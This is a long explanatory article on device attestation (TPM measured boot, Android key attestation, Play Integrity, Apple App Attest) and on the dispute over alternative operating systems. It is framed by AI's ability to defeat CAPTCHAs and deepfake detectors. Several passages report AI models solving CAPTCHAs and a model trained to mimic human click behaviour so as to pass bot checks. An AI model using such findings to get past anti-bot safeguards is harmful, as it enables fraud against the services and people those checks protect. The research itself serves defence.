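# Device attestation against synthetic media and automated fraud, and its cost to user control

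## What device attestation is and why AI has made it a security tool

Device attestation, or remote attestation, lets a phone, computer or camera send a signed statement about its hardware and software to someone who cannot inspect the device. The signature comes from a key inside the device that the owner normally cannot read or copy. The recipient checks the signature and then decides whether to allow, for example, a login, a payment or a label on a photograph. Companies have long used attestation to check laptops before letting them onto an internal network, and media services have used it to stop people extracting the keys that decrypt their content. AI is a major reason it has spread to banking apps, websites and cameras, because AI can now imitate much of what those services used to check.

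Suppose a bank's server receives a request to send 2,000 euros from a customer's account. The password is correct and the message has the right format. The request may have come from the bank's own app on the customer's phone, from a copy of the app that a criminal has altered, or from a script on a rented server that imitates the app. All three can send the same bytes, so the bank needs evidence beyond the message itself to know which one sent it.

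### Attester, verifier, relying party

The usual terms for this come from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party, here the bank, acts on the result. In one of the document's examples, a bank's backend refuses to transact with a system if it cannot confirm that the system is in a good state.

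Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, in *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, a survey by Huawei engineers, set out the exchange step by step:

1. The app asks the bank's server for something that needs protection.
2. The server replies with a challenge, typically a random number that it will use only once.
3. A protected component in the phone examines the state of the system, and sometimes of the app, and signs the findings together with the challenge.
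4. The app passes this evidence to the server, which forwards it to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the claims with reference values that its operator loaded beforehand, and returns a short verdict.
6. The server grants the request or returns an error.

The random number stops an attacker from recording a valid answer and replaying it later. In a common variant, the phone sends its evidence straight to the verifier and then carries the verdict to the bank, like a passport. The phone can store the verdict for later use, but the information it presents will then be older.

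A bank could run its own verifier, but it would have to keep a huge database of every acceptable version of every system its customers might use and decide how much to trust each one. Niemi and colleagues looked at five consumer systems, from Microsoft, Samsung, Google, Apple and Huawei, and found that the operating-system vendor or the device manufacturer supplies the verification service in all of them. The bank therefore receives something like "meets device integrity", and the platform vendor decides what meets that standard.

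An attestation statement would be worth little if the phone's ordinary software wrote it. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 papers by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can force its monitoring software to report a healthy device. The evidence therefore has to come from the root of trust, which is the hardware and manufacturer's key that the operating system cannot reach and on which every other claim about the device depends. Many phones produce this evidence in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that runs isolated from the main operating system and holds keys and sensitive code. Others add a secure co-processor, a small second processor reserved for such work, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or Google's Titan M. The device measures its software as it starts up, and a chain of certificates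 links the signing key to the manufacturer.

### Genuine device, unmodified software, present person

Attestation can help the bank check whether the device is genuine and whether its software is unmodified. It does not establish whether a human being is present, though people often group that question with the other two.

A signature from a key that exists only inside a manufacturer's hardware is good evidence of a genuine device. It rules out a script running on a rented server, unless the script uses a real phone to produce the signature.

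Attestation can check a device's software at two levels. Platform attestation tests whether the operating system is a known-good version and whether only trusted components can get full administrative control. An app integrity check tests whether a request comes from the genuine, unmodified app. Passing the app check doesn't show that the operating system is unmodified, since an untouched banking app can run on a phone whose owner has replaced the operating system. Unmodified software is also not necessarily safe. Niemi and colleagues note that a manufacturer may have endorsed a particular version of an operating system's core without settling whether it is fit for a consumer, a government office or an army. And when a check records the system's state at only one moment, malware can escape notice by changing the system between checks, as Wegscheider and colleagues describe.

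Attestation comes closest to verifying the person when it can confirm that the device will use a key only after someone has unlocked that key, for instance with a fingerprint. The bank then learns that somebody unlocked the key, which is useful, but not who or what chose the payment.

Product descriptions blur the difference between verifying a phone and verifying a person. In April 2026 Google announced a challenge for websites that suspect a bot. The site displays a QR code, and the user scans it with a smartphone to prove their presence, as heise online reported in *Instead of picture puzzles*. The scan directly shows only that a phone scanned the code. A customer may be holding that phone, or it may sit on a rack in a phone farm, a large set of genuine phones that someone runs together to operate many accounts.

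### Puzzles that people find easy

For about two decades, websites used CAPTCHAs to answer the third question by testing visitors directly. Visitors had to type distorted letters or find the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. CAPTCHAs depend on tasks that nearly all people can do and machines cannot, and few such tasks remain.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of recent ones had got it wrong. Within months, the five best of 18 models, most of them released after the question-writing had ended, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions from which the researchers derived the rest. That score is slightly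 inflated because the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three of four testers solved. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the gap between them is not exact, but a website that used such questions to screen out bots would turn away about one person in eleven and let the best models through.

The same models scored lower under a stricter rule. The top five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. The lower score matters to a company that wants to leave a machine unsupervised, but it does little to protect a website, where a model needs only one correct answer and can usually try again. Pictures remain the better obstacle, since errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

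Tests on CAPTCHAs themselves support the same conclusion, though their results vary more. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports a 92.6% success rate for an AI system over 500 real sessions of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used version. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA in simulated web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90% on clean pages, 79% on pages full of distractions and 62% on harder variants. Some of the other models failed whole categories.

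Reports about individual models can therefore conflict even when they are all true. The security writer Bruce Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) relays an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models failing to pick the odd shape out of a set before the challenge expired. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 cleared all 48 levels of a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). The best model an attacker can get matters more to a website than the worst. The outlet also mentions that attackers whose software gets stuck can pay a service to have people solve the puzzle, an older weakness that no puzzle design can fix.

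### Watching how visitors behave

A site can study how a visitor arrived at an answer, which still works better than checking the answer alone. When Song and colleagues accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags behind it formed a plausible solving process, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same types of task, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 97 people and three AI agents on 30 short tasks. On two kinds of CAPTCHA, the agents scored as well as the people, but the order and pattern of their clicks distinguished them. Across the 13 tasks where scores matched, a classifier using only scores separated people from agents at 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With measures of behaviour, it reached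 0.88.

Three of that paper's four authors work for a company that sells such checks, though they also tried to disprove their own result. On three text-based tasks, they tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on millions of human decisions. It passed as human in 44% of runs, against at most 20% for the off-the-shelf agents. Training a model directly on the measured features made its behaviour even more like people's, although most of this advantage disappeared on tasks it had not trained for. So behaviour remains a usable signal for now, mainly against attackers who do not know which features the site measures, since those who do can train on them.

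A second problem with behavioural checks is that automation no longer implies abuse. People have started sending software agents to shop, compare prices and fill in forms for them. Fortune (2026) reported that at Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through programming interfaces, agents' share of monthly calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have released tools for agents to use. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites figures from the security vendor Human Security showing that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during 2025, but agents remained a tiny percentage of the total.

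A bank or shop may want to admit a customer's AI agent and refuse a thief's, but detecting that a visitor is a machine does not distinguish between the two. Bot-detection systems, as Fortune noted, count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, so they miss agents that browse the way people do. Attestation can show that a request came through the genuine app on a genuine phone, but the result would be the same whether the customer or an agent was operating the app.

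### Judging the recording

The older defence against synthetic images and video was to examine the file, by eye or with detection software. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested both methods on silent five-second clips, each showing one person speaking. Of these, 271 were real and 2,420 came from seven recent video generators. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips they saw and 76% of the real ones.

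The paper treats 52.6% as barely above chance, which slightly understates the volunteers' ability. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they were noticing some difference between real and fake clips. But when the generator LTX 2.3 animated the opening frame of a real video, they flagged 25.2% of the results as fake, about the same rate as for real footage. Still images seem no easier to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) collects nine earlier studies of synthetic faces, and in many of them untrained people did about as well as chance.

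The nine software detectors in *DF26* had all been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One scored 94.3 on a recent face-manipulation benchmark but 49.8 on the new clips, where guessing would score 50. The best detector scored 69.7 on the new clips. Old training data explains much of this poor performance. After the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single newer generator, it scored above 93 on three commercial generators it had never seen, but only about 70 on a fourth. Training on clips from either of two other generators brought no real improvement overall. Retraining can therefore help detectors catch newer fakes, but a defender cannot know in advance which ones.

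Detectors perform worse outside the laboratory. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) describes detectors that score 99.6% on the older collection but much lower on deepfakes that have circulated online. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos, compressed as they would be on social networks. Most of the detectors that rely on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, defaulted to "real" and missed most of the fakes.

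Errors in the other direction also do damage, and even a correct result can. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how someone could use an image generator to make a lookalike of a genuine photograph, then cast doubt on the original when a detector correctly labels the lookalike as synthetic. The paper also predicts that generators and detectors will keep improving in response to each other indefinitely, and concludes that nobody can rely on detectors when the stakes are high.

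When a device signs media at the moment of capture, the strength of the signature depends on the key, the hardware that protects it and whatever is in front of the lens, not on how realistic fakes have become.

### Where services use it, and the dispute

Device checks now appear in three main places. Apps, including banking apps, use them to confirm that a genuine copy is running on an approved phone. Websites use them to replace CAPTCHA puzzles or let visitors skip them. Cameras sign photographs so that viewers can check where a file came from.

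Supporters argue that services that can no longer trust faces, puzzles or click patterns need another check, and that a key sealed in hardware is harder to fake than any of these. Critics answer that the key is sealed against the device's owner as well as thieves, so a few platform vendors decide which software people may run on machines they have paid for. They add that people who choose an alternative operating system can lose access to their bank.

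## How a device proves which software it is running

Attestation starts before the operating system does, because an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify its reports. From power-on, each piece of software identifies the next before running it, and a protected component stores the results and signs them on request.

### Measuring a PC as it starts

Modern PCs usually contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a small set of registers. The startup software sends it measurements, each the hash of a piece of code, because the chip does not inspect the disk or memory itself. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

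Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the core idea: starting from power-on, every piece of code measures the next and records the result in a register before running it. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into that register. It can only ask the chip to extend the value already there, by this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the chip joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. Suppose a PC loads its firmware, then a bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), then the core of the operating system, with measurements m1, m2 and m3. The register starts at zero and then takes these values, as Asokan and Paverd show in *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial on the subject:

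- after the firmware: R1 = H(0 || m1)
- after the bootloader: R2 = H(R1 || m2)
- after the operating system's core: R3 = H(R2 || m3)

The last value depends on all three measurements and their order. This matters when a criminal has replaced the bootloader. The firmware measures the altered bootloader before running it, so the register already reflects the change when the criminal's code starts. The altered bootloader can then send the chip any measurements, including the genuine ones in the correct order, but they all come after its own. To reach the accepted value, the criminal would have to find an input that hashes to that number, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. If the register added its measurements together instead, the criminal could choose a later number to cancel out the altered bootloader's measurement.

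The startup registers return to zero only when the machine restarts, and then the firmware measures the altered bootloader again. Nothing measures the first piece of code that runs, so it has to be stored where an attacker cannot change it, and the verifier has to trust it.

### Signing the result

The bank from the earlier example needs a quote, which is a report that the chip itself signs. A program on the PC could read the registers and send their values, but Segall's course slides, *TPM 101*, dismiss this as a "report from software about software".

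To check the device's software, the bank's server sends a random number. The chip combines that number with the register values, signs the result with a private key that it protects, and returns the signature. The server checks the signature and the random number, then looks up the register values in a list of acceptable ones.

Suppose the PC is clean on Monday and infected on Tuesday, and the malware has a copy of Monday's quote. On Tuesday the server sends a new random number, but Monday's quote contains the old one, which can't be changed without breaking the signature. The malware can request a new quote from the chip, but that quote will contain Tuesday's register values.

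Companies can check network equipment in a similar way to PCs, using the procedure Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*.

The list of acceptable values is the weak point in practice. Each register value represents one exact combination of software, so updating any measured piece produces a new value. Asokan and Paverd call such lists very hard to maintain because software packages are so numerous and change so often.

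Quotes can also identify people. Each TPM has one permanent key, which its manufacturer certifies, and two services that both saw this key could tell that they shared a customer. The chip therefore signs quotes with separate attestation keys, of which it can create practically any number. A third party certifies each one after checking the permanent key. Asokan and Paverd note that this third party could collude with the services to link the keys again. They describe a cryptographic scheme that removes the third party, but it does not help if an unusual mix of installed software identifies the customer.

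### Verified boot on Android

A PC that relies on measurement alone will still start with an altered bootloader, and only the quote will reveal the change. Android phones also check signatures as they start, and in their normal state they will not load an operating system that fails the check.

A-SIT Plus describes a chain of checks on a phone's software. Permanent code in the main chip checks the signature on the first bootloader, which then checks a signed list covering the parts of the operating system. While the phone is running, a feature called dm-verity keeps checking those stored parts. Many phones also refuse outdated versions, even correctly signed ones, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a version with a known flaw.

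A phone with a locked bootloader loads only a system with an accepted signature, according to *Device state*, a page in the Android Open Source Project, Google's documentation for Android's public source code. If the bootloader is unlocked, the phone shows a warning and then loads whatever system its owner has installed. Locking or unlocking the bootloader erases the owner's data, so a thief cannot read what was on a stolen phone by unlocking its bootloader.

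The manufacturer's key is built into the phone, but some phones, including Google's Pixels, let the owner add another. The owner unlocks the bootloader, installs an alternative operating system together with its developers' public key, and locks the bootloader again. The phone then checks that system at every start as strictly as it would check the manufacturer's. The documentation requires physical confirmation to add a key, so malware cannot do it remotely.

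The owner of such a phone sees a notice each time it starts. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* suggests the wording "is loading a different operating system", followed by the first eight digits of the key's hash. An unlocked phone shows a stronger warning, which advises against storing sensitive data on it.

Manufacturers can choose whether to support an owner's key. On a phone that doesn't support one, an alternative operating system can run only with the bootloader unlocked, even if its developers have signed it.

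### What the phone certifies

These checks take place inside the phone, and a bank needs evidence of the outcome. Android provides it through key attestation, which works as follows:

1. The bank's server sends a random challenge to its app.
2. The app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new pair of keys and passes on the challenge.
3. The hardware keeps the private key and issues a certificate for the public one. The certificate contains the challenge, a description of the key and the state of the phone at that moment.
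4. The app sends the certificate to the server, along with the other certificates needed to check it.
5. The app can later sign messages, such as payment orders, with the private key, and the bank can tell that they came from the same hardware.

The hardware records the phone's state in the certificate when it creates the key. If a bank requests attestation only when a customer signs up, and still accepts signatures from that key a year later, it is relying on a year-old description of the phone.

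The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines the contents of the certificate. These are the fields that matter most to the bank:

- **Security level** shows where the key is. It can be in ordinary software, in the TEE or in a StrongBox, Android's name for a separate secure chip. Google rates the TEE as moderately resistant to someone who attacks the hardware directly and the StrongBox as highly resistant.
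- **Boot state** is Verified if the phone started with the manufacturer's key, SelfSigned if it started with a key the owner added, and Unverified if the bootloader is unlocked. A further value, Failed, means that the check did not succeed.
- **Boot key** is a hash of the public key that the phone used to check its operating system.
- **Patch level** is the month of the latest security update, written as 202611 for November 2026.
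- **App identity** consists of the name and version of the app that asked for the key, with a hash of its developer's signing certificate.

The boot key avoids much of the trouble with TPM lists. The manufacturer signs every update with the same key, so a server can identify the system by its signer and does not need a new value each month. The certificate also contains a hash of the exact software, which a verifier can use for a more specific check.

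App identity is weaker evidence than the rest of the attestation. The protected hardware gets the boot state and boot key without relying on the operating system, but it relies on the operating system to identify the calling app. The documentation describes this field as the Android platform's "belief". A bank can trust the app identity only as much as it trusts the operating system.

### The chain to Google's root

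A certificate can be trusted only if the key that signed it can be trusted. The phone's attestation key signs the certificate for the bank's new key. The attestation key has its own certificate, signed by another key, and the chain continues up to a root certificate that belongs to Google. The bank's server holds its own copy of the root and checks every signature in the chain.

Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google's guide for people who write such servers, warns that the app can use its new key to sign anything, including another certificate with a false description of the phone, and attach that certificate to the end of a genuine chain. Every signature would still be valid. The server must therefore read only the description closest to the root, which the secure hardware issued, because an attacker may have written any that follow.

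If the chain ends at some other root, Google makes no claim about the hardware. Usually the phone is too old for hardware attestation. Such phones produce a similar certificate in software and sign it with a key that anyone can find in Android's public source code.

Phones that have passed Google's tests for carrying its apps should have attestation keys certified under Google's root. Manufacturers outside that programme may create their own roots, but Google knew of none that had. A server that follows the guide will therefore accept only hardware that Google has approved, whatever operating system it runs.

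### Issuing and revoking keys

Manufacturers used to load attestation keys into phones at the factory, and phones from the same batch shared them. If someone at the factory leaked a key, the only remedy was to revoke it, which could stop customers' phones from that batch from passing attestation.

Google introduced a replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, with Android 12. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explains that each phone generates its own permanent pair of keys, and the private key never leaves the secure hardware. The manufacturer collects only the public key and uploads it to Google. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone creates a supply of attestation keys and sends Google a request signed with its permanent private key. Google's servers identify the phone and return certificates, which generally last up to two months.

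According to the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, a manufacturer can also certify the permanent keys itself, but only if its factory passes a security audit.

Each app receives a different attestation key, so two banks cannot compare keys to find a shared customer. Bires also writes that Google cannot trace an attestation key back to a phone, because the server that identifies the phone does not see the attestation keys. Google owns both that server and the one that sees the keys, though, so this protection depends on the company keeping them separate.

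Google's documents differ on when manufacturers had to adopt the system. Bires announced that it would be mandatory in Android 13, the Android Open Source Project dates the requirement to Android 15, and Android Developers describes support in Android 15 as optional. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only this system.

Google has also introduced a new root certificate. It began signing on 1 February 2026, and since 10 April it has been the only root for phones that receive their keys remotely. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for people who manage Android devices at work, confirms that the switch went ahead. Older phones with factory keys cannot change and still use the old root. A bank's server must accept both roots, and one that has not been updated will now reject genuine newer phones. Android 17 also begins moving the certificates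 to signatures that should withstand quantum computers, as announced in Google's *Security for the Quantum Era*.

Google also publishes a list of certificates that servers should no longer accept. Each entry marks a key as revoked or suspended and can give a reason, such as a stolen key or a software flaw. According to Android Developers, Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones the revocation would affect. Until Google lists the key, a criminal who has it can sign false statements that pass every check. With remote provisioning, Google can revoke a single phone's key.

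A bank can reduce this risk through pinning: after a customer's first attestation, the server can require fresh evidence tied to a key in that same phone. A key leaked from another phone would then be useless against an existing customer, but it could still help a criminal open a new account.

### Three phones and one server

Suppose three customers log in to a bank, each from a Pixel 9. The first phone runs the operating system it came with. The second runs GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system based on Android, with the bootloader locked. The third has an unlocked bootloader. The bank's server sends each phone a challenge and receives three certificates.

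| What the server reads | Stock system | GrapheneOS, locked | Unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid, ends at Google's root | Valid, ends at Google's root | Valid, ends at Google's root |
| Challenge | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Bootloader locked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boot state | Verified | SelfSigned | Unverified |
| Boot key | Hash of the manufacturer's key | Hash of the GrapheneOS key for the Pixel 9, beginning 9e6a8f3e | 32 bytes of zeroes |
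| Patch level | Month of the update, for a system that passed the signature check | Month of the update, for a system that passed the signature check | A month, for a system that the phone would have loaded in any case |
| App identity | Supplied by stock Android | Supplied by GrapheneOS | Supplied by whatever system is running |

All three certificates are genuine. The hardware in the unlocked phone works correctly, and it certifies that the operating system is unverified. The bank has good reason to be wary of this phone, because its owner, or someone who has tampered with it, could have changed any part of the system, including the part that identifies the app.

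The GrapheneOS phone's certificate is as informative as the stock phone's. It shows that the bootloader is locked, that the system passed its signature check, and whose key the phone used for that check. The hardware can therefore attest to an alternative operating system, and if the bank refuses the customer, the reason is a rule on its own server or in a verdict service it chose.

If the bank accepts only Verified phones, it refuses every alternative operating system. If it accepts any SelfSigned phone, a fraudster's phone can pass too, because anyone can generate a key, sign an altered version of Android with it and lock the bootloader. The fraudster's phone would then return SelfSigned, just like the GrapheneOS phone.

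The GrapheneOS project recommends that servers accept Verified phones and also SelfSigned phones whose boot key is on an allowlist. It publishes the keys for its own system, one for each of 21 Pixel models from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a. The fraudster's phone would fail this test, because its boot key is not on the list and the fraudster does not have the GrapheneOS developers' private key.

Under this policy, the bank has to add keys as new models come out and judge whether the developers are competent and honest, because they could sign a version that misidentifies apps. It would have to repeat that judgement for any other system it wanted to admit. Google's approval programme has already done much of this work for stock phones, so a bank may refuse alternatives simply to save effort.

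GrapheneOS argues that no concern about security or fraud can justify refusing its system, which it considers much more secure than the phones that banks accept. The project is judging its own product, and the certificate cannot settle the question because it identifies the system but does not rate its security. A rule that checks only the boot state does not measure security either. A stock phone that last received an update three years ago still returns Verified, so a bank that ignores the patch level would accept it while refusing a GrapheneOS phone with this month's fixes.

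### After startup

Even a recent patch level shows only that the phone has the fixes published by that date. Attackers may know of flaws that the developers have not found, and a signature check does not detect flaws in the code.

The evidence also covers little of what happens after the phone starts. A criminal might take control of the stock phone by sending its owner a message that exploits a flaw in Android. The next certificate will still show a locked bootloader, a Verified boot state and the manufacturer's key, because the phone started correctly. The criminal cannot easily change those fields, because the operating system does not supply them. But it does supply the app identity, so the criminal's program can obtain a certificate in the name of the bank's app.

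dm-verity keeps checking the stored system, but this attack takes place in memory, so the checks do not prevent it. The criminal may not need to add any code. In return-oriented programming, an attacker strings together fragments of legitimate code already in memory, so every file on the phone still matches its hash.

Researchers have tried to extend attestation to software while it runs. Asokan and Paverd describe C-FLAT, a 2016 prototype they helped develop, which applies the TPM's hash rule to each step a program takes. The final number represents the program's path, and the verifier compares it with the numbers for the paths it expects. Each extra repetition of a loop would produce a new valid number, so C-FLAT records loops separately and counts the repetitions. The prototype ran a single-purpose program on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and Asokan and Paverd left open how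 to make the method work for larger systems.

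## How apps check a phone: Play Integrity and App Attest

A bank could ask each phone for its hardware certificate and check it on the bank's own server, but few developers have done so. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) cites earlier research that found key attestation in only five of 112,886 Android apps. Apps more often use a service that the platform vendor runs, either Google's Play Integrity API on Android or Apple's App Attest on iPhones and other Apple devices.

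Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet Attestation, which according to Google (2017) dates from March 2015. SafetyNet also examined the phone and returned a signed result, but developers struggled to use it properly. Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021) analysed 163,773 leading apps and found 62 that tried to use SafetyNet against tampering, none of which did the checks correctly. For example, an app gains nothing by verifying the result on the phone, because a criminal who alters the app can also remove the verification. Google launched Play Integrity in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025.

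### One payment through Play Integrity

Suppose a customer uses the bank's Android app to send 2,000 euros to a landlord. The app has already contacted Google Play, perhaps when it opened, so that part of the assessment is waiting on the phone. Google's *Make a standard API request* describes the remaining steps:

1. The app calculates a hash of the payment request, including the amount and the landlord's account number.
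2. It gives the hash to Google Play on the phone and asks for an integrity token.
3. Google Play returns the token, a signed and encrypted result that contains the hash. The app cannot read it.
4. The app sends the payment request and the token to the bank's server.
5. The server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts it, verifies it and returns the verdicts as plain text.
6. The bank's server hashes the payment request it received and compares the result with the hash in the token. It then reads the verdicts and decides whether to pay, ask for more proof or refuse.

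If a criminal intercepts the message and changes the account number, the two hashes no longer match. Without the hash, the token would show only that some phone had passed the check, and the criminal could attach it to a different payment.

The criminal might also send the same message twice. Google protects against this by returning blank verdicts if a server asks it to decrypt the same token repeatedly. For its most sensitive actions, the bank can make a "classic" request, which includes a random number from the bank's server. Google then assesses the phone again, which takes a few seconds instead of a few hundred milliseconds. According to Google's *Make a classic API request*, the bank can also download keys and decrypt these tokens itself, although Google still makes the assessment.

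The bank has to enforce the result on its server. In a small laboratory test for *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android*, Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues reused a random number in classic requests. Play Integrity kept returning valid results, and only the researchers' own server blocked the repeats. They also altered a running app so that it never requested a token, an attack that succeeds against any server that accepts requests without one.

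### App, licence and device verdicts

The decrypted token contains three verdicts by default, which Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines.

The app verdict shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes. If a criminal alters the bank's app, the copy needs a new signature, and the verdict becomes "unrecognized version".

The licence verdict shows whether the user's account obtained the app from Google Play. A customer who installs the app from elsewhere is "unlicensed" even if the copy is unaltered.

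The device verdict uses labels to show which integrity standards the phone meets. The default label is "meets device integrity", and developers can ask for two more, basic and strong. The verdict is blank if none of the standards are met, for instance because the app is running in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

Google also offers optional signals:

- Recent device activity shows how many tokens the app has requested on that phone in the past hour. The highest level starts above 50 for standard requests.
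- Device recall lets the bank store three yes-or-no values about a phone on Google's servers. They survive a factory reset, so the bank can recognise a phone it has linked to fraud.
- App access risk shows whether other apps could record the screen or control the phone.

If an AI agent operating the bank's app relies on those permissions, app access risk might reveal the agent, but not whom it works for.

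### Basic, device and strong

Google tightened all three Play Integrity tiers for phones running Android 13 or later and left the rules unchanged for phones on earlier versions. *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024) announced this in December 2024. The change took effect for all apps in May 2025.

| Tier | Old rule, still in force on Android 12 and earlier | Android 13 and later since May 2025 | Google's estimate of the effect |
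|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Phone passes basic system checks; bootloader may be unlocked | Phone has an attestation key under Google's root; bootloader may be unlocked | About 0.4% fewer basic results |
| Device | Certified Android, with hardware evidence where available and software evidence otherwise | Certified Android, with hardware evidence of a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system | About 0.4% |
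| Strong | Certified Android, with hardware evidence that the phone started correctly | Everything in the device tier, plus security updates from the past year for all parts of the system | About 14.5% fewer strong results |

The estimates come from Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. The device tier changed little because Play Integrity already used hardware evidence on these phones.

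The percentages count results, and one phone can produce many results if an app checks it at every login, so they do not show how many phones or people lost a label. Google's wording suggests that about 145 of every 1,000 strong results under the old rule would no longer qualify. The figures are also averages across apps, so a bank whose customers keep their phones longer could see a larger drop.

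Google now returns a "licensed" verdict only if Google Play installed or updated the app, which reduced licensed results by an estimated 2.5%. On Android 13 and later, it applies the same condition to nearly all optional signals, and an estimated 7% fewer results include them. The basic and strong labels are both optional signals, so if a customer gets the bank's app from outside Google Play, the bank can learn whether the phone meets the device tier but cannot receive a strong label, even for a fully updated phone.

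Because there are two sets of rules, a phone on Android 12 can earn the strong label after years without an update, while a phone on Android 15 loses it after 13 months without one. In a test by Vargas and colleagues, a phone on Android 11 received the strong label, but phones on Android 13 and 15 received only the basic and device labels. Vargas and colleagues attribute such differences to the phones' hardware, though the update rule could also explain them.

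Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* treats the strong tier on older Android versions as equivalent to the device tier on newer ones. A bank can request the Android version along with the verdict and set a different requirement for each version.

Services have chosen different tiers. The makers of Ingress, a location-based phone game, moved to the basic tier in February 2025 to admit more legitimate players while still looking for bots and cheats (*Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*). The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's guidance for the national digital identity wallet requires the strong tier on Android 13 and later. It also provides for copies of the app from outside Google Play, but under Google's rules those copies would not receive a strong label.

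Elliott recommends that developers have a fallback for customers whose phones lack the strong label. Google's service does not block anyone itself, so a bank could ask those customers for extra proof of identity or set a lower payment limit.

### App Attest

Apple introduced App Attest with iOS 14 in 2020, as MacRumors (2020) reported. Apple's server takes part when an app registers a key, and the phone then uses that key to sign later requests without contacting Apple. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains the registration:

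1. The bank's app asks for a new pair of keys. The Secure Enclave creates them and keeps the private key.
2. The bank's server sends a challenge.
3. The phone sends Apple evidence about its hardware and how it started. Apple's server checks this and returns an attestation, which includes a chain of certificates.
4. The app passes the attestation to the bank's server, which checks the certificates, the challenge and the app's identity. It then stores the public key with the customer's account.

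The app's identity combines its name with an identifier for its developer. If a criminal alters the app and signs it again, the attestation will contain the criminal's identifier.

When the customer makes a payment, the server sends a new challenge. The app includes it in the payment message, and the phone signs a hash of that message with the registered key. Apple calls the result an assertion, and it contains a counter that rises with every signature. If the counter was 41 for the customer's last payment, it must be higher for the next, so the server can reject an old message that a criminal sends again.

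The key lasts as long as the app stays installed, including through updates, so the hardware evidence can be much older than the payment. The app needs a new key after a reinstall or after the phone is restored from a backup, so Apple advises developers not to treat a new key as proof of fraud. Since iOS 27, attestations and assertions also contain the app's version and how it was launched, which can reveal a copy running outside the App Store.

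App Attest has no equivalent of Play Integrity's basic, device and strong tiers. Apple does provide a fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys that one app has registered on a device in the past 30 days. A high count could mean that a compromised phone is obtaining valid attestations for altered apps on other devices. Ordinary reinstalls also raise the count, and Apple recommends against blocking anyone based on the count alone.

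Neither service continuously monitors an app after it has loaded. In *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) propose using a recent feature of ARM processors to create a protected area inside the app's memory, from which monitoring code could watch the rest of the app. In their prototype, frequent checks had roughly 50 times less overhead than checks from a separate process. The design still relies on the core of the operating system being sound.

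### App Attest on the Mac

Apple extended App Attest to the Mac with macOS 27 in 2026. Macs need an additional check because their owners can turn off some system protections. These include full security mode, which verifies the operating system, and System Integrity Protection, which guards system files and blocks unauthorised code. Both are on by default.

On a Mac, App Attest creates each key with a policy that requires both protections. The certificate records the security conditions that applied in a field that the bank's server has to check. In Apple's example, a fraudster disables System Integrity Protection, alters an app and tampers with the App Attest software. The server can still detect that System Integrity Protection is off, but it would get the same result if an owner had turned it off for a harmless reason.

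A bank cannot yet expect every customer's Mac to pass App Attest. Intel Macs cannot run macOS 27, according to iTnews' *Apple bumps up security in fresh operating system releases*. An Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* that App Attest works only in full Mac apps that a user is running, not in background services. Another engineer wrote in *macOS support?* that iPad apps running on a Mac can also use it.

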